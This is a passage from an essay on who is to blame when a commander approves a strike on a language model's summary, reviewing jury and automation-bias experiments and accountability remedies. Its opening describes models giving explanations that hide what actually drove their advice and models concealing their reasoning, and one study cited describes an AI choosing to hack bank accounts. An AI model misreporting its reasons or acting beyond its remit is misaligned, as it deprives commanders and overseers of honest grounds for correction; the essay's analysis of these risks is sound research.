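Suppose the captain's request had mentioned that the colonel was keen to strike. This might have biased the model's advice towards a strike, with guards and vehicles cited as the justification. A reader would not have known from the advice that the colonel's keenness had influenced it.

These tests used multiple-choice questions and models from 2023 and 2025, so the percentages do not carry over to a current model or a targeting file. Written reasoning can also be more revealing than these results suggest. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. This becomes less reassuring as models become able to do harder tasks without doing so. People also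 misreport their reasons, as psychologists have known since the 1970s, but a commander can hold them to what they say.

A commander who found the model's explanation convincing may still have a defence. If the model advises "Strike, because report 12 counts ten armed men", a staff officer can verify in a minute that the report contains this count, but nobody in the headquarters can verify that the count led the model to its advice. If the staff confirmed the facts and searched for evidence against the strike, the decision may be well founded even if the model's explanation of itself was false. If the commander merely found the explanation persuasive, it is no excuse. Blame would shift to the officers' trainers if they had taught that such explanations were reliable.

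### Where the answers disagree about the colonel

| Answer | Is the colonel to blame? | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | No, if the colonel could not have known about the clinic | A feasible way of finding out |
| Culpable ignorance | Yes, for not asking who had read the reports | On the strict view, never having thought of the question |
| Trust in an expert | Yes, unless there were good grounds to trust the page | Good results on similar files, or a false assurance from the captain |
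| Acceptance in advance | The colonel answers, whatever care the colonel took, but only after accepting the risk | Pressure to sign, or a general who signed instead |
| Moral command responsibility | Yes, for poor supervision | A proper check that the captain carried out badly |
| Simpson's account | No, if the colonel followed the guidance on the model's use | A breach of that guidance |

The accounts disagree most if the guidance allowed officers to act on unread summaries. On Simpson's account, the people who wrote the guidance are responsible and the colonel is not. Under tracing, they are responsible too, but the colonel is still partly to blame, because an experienced officer with time to spare should see that a page about a possible target needs checking. Tracing gives the better verdict in this case. The guidance makes the colonel's mistake more understandable and reduces the blame,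 but the colonel could have asked the captain a question without understanding the model.

If the colonel had asked, and the captain had falsely claimed to have read everything, the colonel would not be at fault under culpable ignorance, trust in an expert or moral command responsibility. Most of the blame would fall on the captain. Acceptance in advance is the only account under which the colonel would still have to answer, which shows that it is very different from a judgment of fault.

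The families might also want to know whose decision it was. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, distinguishes whether a person is open to blame for a decision, whether they can explain it, and whether it reflects their own values. He imagines a recruiter who follows a program's ranking without understanding what it counts as a good candidate, so the choice is less hers than it appears. Similarly, if the page had described the risk to civilians as "low", and the colonel had accepted the word without knowing what level of harm it covered, the judgment about acceptable deaths would not have been fully the colonel's. The colonel would be no less blameworthy, because it is careless to adopt such a judgment unexamined, but would be unable to give the relatives the reason for the deaths, which Sparrow thinks they are owed.

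## How people assign blame when an AI was consulted

Investigating officers, the members of a court-martial or a civil jury will decide how much blame the colonel receives in practice. Psychologists and lawyers have begun to test how people judge someone who consulted an AI before making a harmful decision, but no published experiment seems to have tested how officers judge a commander who acted on a language model's summary. The closest evidence comes from medicine, in cases where a doctor follows or rejects software's advice and a patient is harmed.

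### Doctors who accept or reject the advice

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults who matched the population in age, race and sex. Each read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a low rating means more blame.

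Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors from German university hospitals. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

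| Advice and decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised, doctor accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose advised, doctor accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose advised, doctor rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose advised, doctor rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group judged the doctor who rejected standard advice most harshly. In the 2020 study, the average ratings for accepting and rejecting such advice differed by 1.90 points, an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 1.14. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

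That gap combines two faults, because a doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both ordinary practice and the AI's recommendation. The average ratings separate the two. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose were rated 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it (5.77 against 4.55), and the AI's support made the same difference for doctors who gave the unusual dose (5.09 against 3.87). Following ordinary practice raised ratings by only 0.68 points, so the AI's support had almost twice the effect. For the US public in 2023, both effects were much smaller, at 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for ordinary practice. People may have become more used to AI, but the researchers had also changed the wording of the question.

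The US public judged doctors who accepted the AI's advice more kindly on average than those who rejected advice, even though the advice turned out to be wrong for the patient in both "accept" versions. A colonel who follows a misleading page may also get more sympathy than one who overrides a sound page. The comparison is limited because regulators had approved the AI system in the story and the hospital used it routinely, whereas the captain's summarising tool may not have been tested on files like this one.

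The German doctors were also more lenient than the US public, by an average of 0.67 points. Nationality does not explain this, because the German public was slightly harsher than the American one. Doctors probably judge other doctors more leniently, and the officers on a court-martial might do the same for a fellow officer.

### Radiologists who miss what the software found

Tobia and colleagues had no version without an AI, so their results cannot show whether consulting one raises or lowers blame overall. Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues included such a version in a study of radiologists. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiology news site behind AuntMinnie's *If AI finds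 an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

| What the jurors heard | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

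When the radiologist ignored a correct AI alarm about the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points. When the AI also missed the bleed, its mistake did not reliably help or hurt him. The compound strike is closer to the second case, since the model and the colonel both overlooked the clinic. But jurors might be less forgiving of the colonel, because he had seen only the model's page, while the radiologist had looked at the scan himself.

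Telling jurors the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. That effect is partly reasonable, because an alarm that is wrong half the time is weaker evidence of a bleed. In the cancer case, the error rates made a difference of only six or seven points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

Lawyers can describe the same errors with very different rates. In the earlier example of a model that labels 1,000 sites, the colonel's lawyer would point out that only 7 per cent of the "military" labels were wrong, while the prosecutor would say that the model mislabelled 30 per cent of the civilian sites.

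Baird, Bernstein and others then used the brain bleed case to test whether the radiologist's routine affects blame. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that they gave 282 people one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, he read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. He missed the bleed in both. Nearly 75 per cent said that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in his duty of care, against 53 per cent for the one who read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56 per cent in the earlier experiment's version without an AI.

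The patient suffered the same brain damage either way, so participants were judging the care taken as well as the result. The reasonable commander standard requires the same. A colonel who wrote down a view of the target before opening the model's page would probably be blamed less too. The colonel would deserve that if the view rested on real evidence, but not for simply looking at the same summary twice.

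Baird worries that radiologists have an incentive to go along with every alarm from the AI, because they know that a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". This causes patients anxiety and leads to extra scans. In a commander, the same habit would be much more dangerous when the AI's advice is to strike than when it is a warning about civilians.

### Dividing blame between a person and a machine

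The mock jurors judged only the doctor. Other experiments ask people to judge the machine as well, and their results conflict.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. They read about a bank worker who was paired with either a human colleague or an AI system. The pair had made a lending mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and the story didn't indicate which of the two was at fault. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much of the responsibility belonged to the first worker, who in some versions was the participant.

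The human got 7 to 14 points more blame when the teammate was an AI, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71. The increase appeared even when participants were judging themselves. It seems to come largely from the belief that an AI has little freedom to act. That belief accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect in the study that measured it.

People can take more blame when paired with an AI than with a human teammate and still take less than half. In the first study, people paired with an AI took an average of 48 points out of 100. On the slider, every point added to the human also came off the teammate. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, a study connected with West Point, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) had university students rate operators, developers and the AI separately after automation failures, and the ratings added up to more than 100 per cent. Such a total need not be a mistake,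 although the two researchers regard it as not wholly rational. If the captain should have opened the reports and the colonel should have asked about them, each can be fully responsible for a separate failure.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) tested cases in which a person and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Its three studies, with 628 people, covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever of the two had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the person or the machine. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. A panel that has heard how badly the model performed may therefore blame the commander less, even if the commander's own failure is unchanged.

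People can also blame the machine more than its user. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asks an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants' average blame ratings, out of 100, were 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. The AI in this scenario chose the crime by itself, which is quite different from leaving a line out of a summary.

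People can assign part of the blame to an AI that only gives advice. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports a study in which Louis Longin and colleagues asked 940 people about a driver with a warning system. Participants held the system partly responsible for what happened if it used AI, but not if it was an ordinary instrument, even though they insisted that the AI was only a tool. They also gave the AI more credit for an avoided crash than blame for an accident, so the driver's share of responsibility depended partly on the outcome.

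All these are opinions about invented people, given by participants with nothing at stake. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, used real money. Some participants made a selfish or a generous choice, either without advice or after reading advice from a person or an AI. Other participants could then spend some of their own money to punish the first group. They punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and more if it had encouraged generosity. They held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a person, but did not punish them more. Selfishness is a different wrong from carelessness, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people would judge the colonel, but it suggests that ratings of responsibility can be a poor guide to punishment.

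### Military scenarios

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. They varied how much a drone did by itself and asked how much its operator was to blame when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the drone was more autonomous.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* turns Sparrow's thought experiment into a survey of 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot, either an experienced man or an autonomous system, bombs surrendering soldiers instead. People partly excused the humans involved when the pilot was an autonomous system. However, the general had ordered a lawful attack, while the colonel approved the strike that killed the civilians.

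Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, tested whether a machine's apparent rank affects how people assign blame. Thirty-one participants, recruited through a Facebook advertisement, each played 24 short rounds of a game in which they guided aircraft past enemy fire to a landing strip. An artificial teammate suggested routes and made mistakes at a fixed rate. It had a human-like or machine-like face and one, two or three stars, marking it as the player's subordinate, equal or superior. After each round, the players divided the blame for any failure. They took more of it themselves when the teammate looked human and ranked below them.

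If that holds for officers, Perry's advice to treat a language model as a junior lieutenant could make them more willing to take responsibility for its mistakes, and presenting it as a senior expert could make them less willing. The evidence for either effect is weak because it comes from 31 people playing a game, and they were judging their own blame, whereas a panel judges someone else's.

Gall and Stanton also describe a 2019 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which a drone pilot must either launch a strike that may kill a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed an artificial agent about equally for either choice. The law of war gives more reason to fault launching, since holding fire breaks none of its rules on attacks. Panel members who share the public's instinct could blame a colonel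 too much for waiting.

Three related studies of military officers and cadets measured whether people trust or use an AI's output, but not whom they blame when it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) covers 236 West Point cadets. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two US war colleges in *AI, trust, and the war room*. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*

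### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it, rather than the system or its makers. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Her evidence comes from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts focused on the mistakes of operators and pilots.

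The experiments give her argument mixed support.

| Experiment | What happened to the human's share | Support for a crumple zone |
|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Higher with an AI teammate than with a human one | Yes |
| Leib and colleagues | More responsibility after an AI's advice than a person's, but equal punishment | Partial |
| Baird and colleagues | No reliable change when the AI made the same mistake | No |
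| Meier and colleagues | Depended on who had broken a norm | No |
| Zwald and colleagues | Lower as the machine became more autonomous | No, the reverse |
| *Human Attribution of Causality to AI* | Lower than the AI's when the AI chose the crime | No |

Baird and colleagues also found that jurors are harsher on a radiologist who ignores a correct alarm. This does not support Elish's claim that blame falls on whoever was closest to the failure, because the radiologist had useful information and did not act on it.

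Much of the disagreement disappears if people blame the human when they see the machine as a tool and blame the machine when it seems to act on its own. Nyilasy and colleagues' finding about freedom to act and the fall in blame for operators of more autonomous drones both support this. A model that drafts a page for a colonel to approve looks like a tool, so the colonel in the compound case is more likely to become a crumple zone than a human involved in a strike by an autonomous weapon, though no experiment has tested this directly.

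Elish's complaint is also about fairness, which a blame rating cannot measure. The colonel could have waited two hours and asked a question, so heavy blame may be correct. The captain who never had access to the 40 reports fits her description much better. To test for unfair blame, researchers would have to vary how much control the person had and include more than one person. Most of these experiments include only one human, and none includes a general who set the deadline. Crootof (2026) blames the institution in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, but a participant given a slider marked "human" and "AI" cannot choose the institution.

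### From a rating to a verdict

The participants read a short story, mostly alone and online, and answered within minutes, whereas real jurors hear rival experts for days and then argue with one another. Courts also cannot screen jurors for attention in the same way. About a third of the people who completed Tobia and colleagues' survey failed questions about the story. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, although the results held with them included.

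Deliberation and voting rules can enlarge a difference as well as reduce it. In a US general court-martial, eight members normally hear a case that does not carry the death penalty, and six of them must agree to convict. If each votes "guilty" independently with probability $p$, the chance of a conviction is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{8} \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k}.$$

If members voted like the people who judged the two radiologists, the chance of conviction would be about 19 per cent with $p = 0.53$ and about 68 per cent with $p = 0.75$. A modest bias in each member's opinion deserves attention because a 22-point difference in how likely each member is to vote for conviction becomes a 49-point difference in the chance of conviction. Both figures are far too high for an actual trial, because real members influence one another and a criminal charge needs much stronger proof than a claim of negligence.

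### Safeguards for an investigator or panel

The most useful safeguard against hindsight bias is for a panel to judge the commander's decision before learning its outcome. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants learned that the city had declined to pay and a flood had followed, and most of them called the same choice negligent. Warning people about hindsight bias made no significant difference, so telling a panel to ignore the deaths that followed a decision is unlikely to work.

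Withholding the outcome works better but takes preparation. Someone outside the panel can prepare a file on the compound strike that stops at the colonel's approval. Since officers will guess that any strike they are asked to review ended badly, the same person should mix in files on several approvals that went well. Each member then writes down what a reasonable commander would have checked, and signs it, before anyone sees the outcomes. The panel cannot honestly do this for a strike as famous as Minab. Officers from an allied force could review a version with the place and date changed, though some would still recognise it.

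The panel should also put the same questions to a commander who followed the advice and to one who rejected it:

- What did the commander believe about the target before reading the model's output?
- What did the commander know about the model's errors on similar files?
- What evidence, other than the output itself, supported accepting or rejecting it?
- Which further checks were feasible, and who decided against them?
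- Did the commander record a reason before the result was known?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives doctors similar advice. It recommends that they be able to justify accepting or overriding a system's recommendation with reasons other than that the system made it, and that they write the justification down. Unless a panel asks for such reasons, it could easily treat agreement with the model as a sign of care and disagreement as a sign of arrogance, as many of the mock jurors seem to have done. Still, overriding a warning about civilians needs better evidence than overriding a recommendation to strike, because the law presumes that a doubtful target is protected.

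To check whether the word "AI" is affecting its judgment, a panel can have a few outside officers read a copy of the case in which a junior analyst wrote the page. If they are much easier or harder on the colonel than the panel is, the panel should look for a reason. There may be a good one, such as the colonel's chance to question an analyst about the missing report. If nobody can find one, the panel members are probably reacting to the machine rather than to what the colonel did.

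Members should judge each person in writing against that person's own duty before comparing any of them. If members divided 100 points of blame instead, the captain's failure could reduce the colonel's share, and the model's failure could reduce both of theirs. The list of people to judge should come from both the decision record and the orders behind it, because the record alone would omit the general who allowed four minutes for the decision.

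## Does shared blame make officers accept advice unchecked?

If officers expect more sympathy from a panel for following a language model's advice than for overriding it, as the mock verdicts on doctors suggest they might, they have a selfish reason to follow it. According to Dobos and colleagues, some military ethicists fear that people who can blame their technology for a mistake will take less care to avoid one. Cummings had already warned in 2006, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that decision support systems could weaken a user's sense of responsibility and so erode accountability.

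### The penalties as the officer sees them

Suppose an officer cares only about avoiding punishment and has to follow or reject a piece of advice. Let $p$ be the officer's estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong, $F$ the penalty for following bad advice and $R$ the penalty for rejecting good advice. Following costs the officer $pF$ on average, and rejecting costs $(1-p)R$. Rejecting is the safer choice only if

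$$pF > (1-p)R, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{R}{F+R}.$$

With equal penalties the threshold is 50 per cent, so the officer does whatever seems more likely to be right. If the vendor and the general who approved the tool take most of the blame for bad advice, $F$ might fall from 10 to 2. The officer still takes all the blame for wrongly overriding the tool, so $R$ stays at 10 and the threshold rises to 10/12, or 83 per cent. An officer who is 60 per cent sure that the advice is wrong still follows it, because the expected penalty is 1.2 for following it and 4 for rejecting it.

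The colonel in the compound case could also have ordered a check. Suppose a check always reveals whether the advice is right, and the officer minds the time and trouble as much as a penalty of 1.5. The officer will order one only if the expected penalties for following and for rejecting the advice are both higher than that. When the penalty for either mistake is 10, this is true for any $p$ between 15 and 85 per cent. When shared blame lowers $F$ to 2, it is true only between 75 and 85 per cent. An officer who sees a 30 per cent risk of error would therefore check the advice under equal penalties but not under shared blame. Losing this reason to check may do more harm than the incentive to follow advice that is probably wrong, since few officers would knowingly do that.

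The calculation leaves out conscience. Most officers would dread killing civilians even if nobody punished them for it. If that dread adds 40 to an officer's loss from following bad advice to strike, and the fear of letting an enemy escape adds 10 to the loss from rejecting good advice, the threshold drops from 83 to 32 per cent. Conscience can therefore outweigh the effect of shared blame, but only if the officer considers that the advice might be wrong.

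It also treats all advice alike, although following bad advice to strike usually does more harm than following a false warning. The chance of being caught differs too, because nobody investigates a strike that never happened. $R$ may therefore be small in practice unless an impatient superior is watching.

The biggest simplification is assuming that the officer has an estimate $p$ at all. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, distinguish two reasons for relying too much on a machine. One is "moral buffering", a self-serving and often unconscious tendency to defer to a machine to avoid guilt if things go wrong. The other is a tendency to save mental effort. An officer who is saving effort would accept the page unchecked even if nobody else shared the blame. Separating these explanations requires an experiment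 that changes only who will answer for a mistake. Field reports can't do this. The 20-second approvals reported from Gaza would fit either explanation, and *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests they were probably misreported.

### What people do with advice when nobody varies the blame

The most reassuring results come from the 236 West Point cadets tested in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 young people with some university education who had taken the same test in 2022. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials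 with wrong advice are counted, the estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and familiarity with AI.

Both groups apparently rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably inflated. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and 44 per cent of them came with advice from an AI, which makes about 519 trials. The researchers analysed 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

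The experiment measured how often cadets accepted advice but did not vary responsibility, so its evidence about blame is indirect. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), but it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. They seem to have been judging the adviser's reliability more than looking for a machine to blame.

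*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell from about 72 to 54 per cent, little better than guessing. In a second experiment, with robots on a screen, most people also changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

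The robot told participants that the final decision was theirs, and the researchers did not vary responsibility. People who deferred to the robot had been less confident than those who did not (49 versus 66 out of 100), and their confidence did not rise afterwards. They may have been glad to share the decision, but an unsure person can also sensibly accept a second opinion without becoming more confident. Participants who considered the robot more intelligent deferred more often, which suggests that they trusted its competence.

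Much of the difference between the two studies probably arose because the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues had taken the evidence away. The colonel, who had one page and 40 unread reports, was more like the people advised by the robot, but could have asked for the evidence.

A longer study, *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), followed 62 US military cadets who spent three months working with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a robot with a human-like face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The share was almost the same among cadets advised by the robot (49 per cent) and by the person (48 per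 cent). The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

The researchers varied the kind of adviser but not responsibility. If people defer to machines because machines can absorb blame, the robot should perhaps have had more influence than the human, but the groups were so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no control group of cadets who answered again without advice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. A commander should worry about how easily the order of the advice swayed people on a question with no factual answer.

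The Australian Army's experiment, however, suggests that officers do not simply accept advice unchecked. Its 81 trainee officers each watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels did not significantly affect the decisions, even after the researchers blurred the footage for 27 of the participants. The briefing had warned that labels could be wrong, and many participants said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake.

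The participants ignored the software, but that did not make them careful. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that, with clear footage, about two-thirds of participants would shoot a person in military clothing who was holding an oddly shaped camera. They also report that participants tended to hesitate before firing, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. The study did not vary how much responsibility participants had, and the software's labels only named objects, so participants who fired had no recommendation to blame.

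People may check more when they have something at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the studies that found the bias used online workers who are paid to finish quickly. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations. But experts are also better at spotting mistakes, so incentives may not fully explain the difference.

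### Experiments that made people accountable

People may accept wrong advice even when there is no blame to share. In a NASA-funded study from before most people had heard of AI, described in *Automation*, Skitka had 40 students monitor a simulated cockpit with a computer aid. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six instructions. The students risked no punishment for mistakes, so saved effort or misplaced trust explains this better than a wish to escape blame. The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it.

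Burdick, Skitka and colleagues reported in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996) that people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias in a simulated cockpit. In a fuller experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants responsible for the quality of their decisions before they began. According to *Check the box!* (2023), these participants verified the aid's recommendations more often and made better decisions. This is the best evidence that responsibility affects how much people check, because the researchers directly changed who was held responsible.

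Later results are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* partly replicated the earlier finding in a simulated combat identification task, in which 52 undergraduates used an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. People with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if they were accountable for their performance.

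Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. But the feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be more inclined to do both.

*Check the box!* tested whether making people responsible for a decision leads them to check an AI's advice more. Its 93 participants, most of them psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. In each task, the dashboard had misjudged three of the ten. One group read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasons. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not check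 more. Another group, who read only that similar systems had made errors and that they should verify the assessments, did check more.

The result suggests that reminding officers they are responsible may not stop them from accepting advice unchecked. In the penalty calculation, a warning about errors raises $p$, while a reminder of responsibility raises $F$. If people think the dashboard is reliable, $p$ is tiny, so raising $F$ still gives them little reason to check. However, the experiment had only about 31 people in each instruction group, so it could have missed a small effect.

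The presence of an authority figure may also explain some of the disagreement. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier published studies of accountability in people working with automation, and in past work the researcher had been in the room. He had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner and no researcher watching. Those who expected an interview afterwards shared resources differently and got different scores from those who thought nobody was collecting data, but they did not rate themselves significantly more ready to justify their decisions. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last. An experiment of an hour or so may therefore be a poor guide to an officer who approves machine-drafted pages every night for a year.

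The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. That is a fair reading, but it does not confirm that shared blame makes officers accept advice unchecked. The experiments compared people who were accountable with people who were not. None appears to have compared officers told that they alone would answer for following a language model's advice with officers told that the vendor and a general would answer with them. The nearest evidence is from *Check the box!*, which reports that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so sharing responsibility with a colleague neither worsened the bias nor provided an effective second check.

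### When the blame is too heavy

Increasing personal blame to make officers more careful can also make them reject advice that is probably right. Suppose the penalty for following bad advice rises to 40 while the penalty for rejecting good advice stays at 10. The chance of error at which an officer rejects advice then falls to 20 per cent, so an officer who thinks the advice is 75 per cent likely to be right will reject it. That caution may be welcome when the advice is to strike a building, but it could be disastrous when the advice is to move troops out of range of enemy guns.

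Officers may also disregard warnings about civilians. If superiors punish them severely for letting targets escape, officers have more to fear from heeding a false warning than from ignoring a true one, and may strike even when the warning is probably right. Disbelieving a machine can kill as many people as trusting it. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though they had correct data about it.

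Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest another way accountability could backfire. People who expect to justify themselves examine advice more critically, and they tend to judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for being imperfect. An accountable person who sees a published accuracy of 95 per cent might therefore focus on the other 5 per cent and rely on the algorithm less than they should. The Australian trainees' loss of trust after one wrong label is consistent with this.

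Heavy blame can also make officers avoid deciding. If both penalties double from 10 to 20, the threshold stays at 50 per cent, but the range in which following and rejecting the advice both carry an expected penalty above 1.5 widens from 15–85 per cent to 7.5–92.5 per cent. An officer in that range would rather check the advice than decide without checking, but will pass the decision to a general instead if doing that carries a penalty of only 1. The general then receives the doubtful cases without anyone having read the reports.

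Penalizing officers for skipping the check avoids most of this. If the penalty for skipping a required check is 2 whatever happens afterwards, and the effort of checking is 1.5 on the same scale, the check is always worth making. The officer does not need to fear the outcome and has no reason to reject advice that the check has confirmed. This works only if somebody inspects approvals that ended well, since otherwise the officer will expect the penalty only after a disaster.

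### Remedies and the links they act on

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scrutiny of accepting and rejecting | The balance between $F$ and $R$ | An officer who never thinks about penalties |
| A stated reason for accepting | The effort saved by accepting | Reasons copied from the advice |
| A judgment recorded before seeing the advice | The officer's own estimate, $p$ | An officer with no other evidence |

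Equal scrutiny of accepted and overridden advice addresses shared blame most directly, because a command that reviews only overrides teaches its officers that agreeing with the machine is safe. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of people who work with AI. Such tests have to measure both whether people catch the AI's errors and whether they leave its correct output alone, since a person who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless. Equal scrutiny does not require equal penalties, and $F$ should be larger for advice to strike because the harms are unequal.

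Even a little extra paperwork for rejecting advice can lead people to accept more of it. In the experiment described in *Bias in the Loop*, participants who had to type in the correct value when they flagged an AI's mistake made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. A targeting screen would probably have the same effect if it required a paragraph to decline a recommendation but only one click to approve it. The simplest fix is to ask for a reason in both cases.

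Asking officers for a reason does not guarantee that they check the advice. In *Check the box!*, the group that expected questions about their reasons checked no more than anyone else. It should work better if the reason has to cite something other than the advice, such as a report number or the time of an image, because the officer must open a source to find one. A review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which Wilkins cites, found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know what their audience thought. An inspector from another command would therefore be a better audience for a colonel justifying a strike than a general known to want it.

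An officer who records a judgment before seeing the machine's advice has an estimate that the machine did not influence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites studies in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. But everyone in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first, so the procedure may have contributed to their good results along with their training. Even if an officer gives way to the advice, the recorded judgment lets a reviewer see that the advice changed the decision and ask what evidence justified the change. The colonel, who had no separate knowledge of the compound, could honestly have written only "I don't know who uses this building", which was reason enough to send the captain back to the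 reports.

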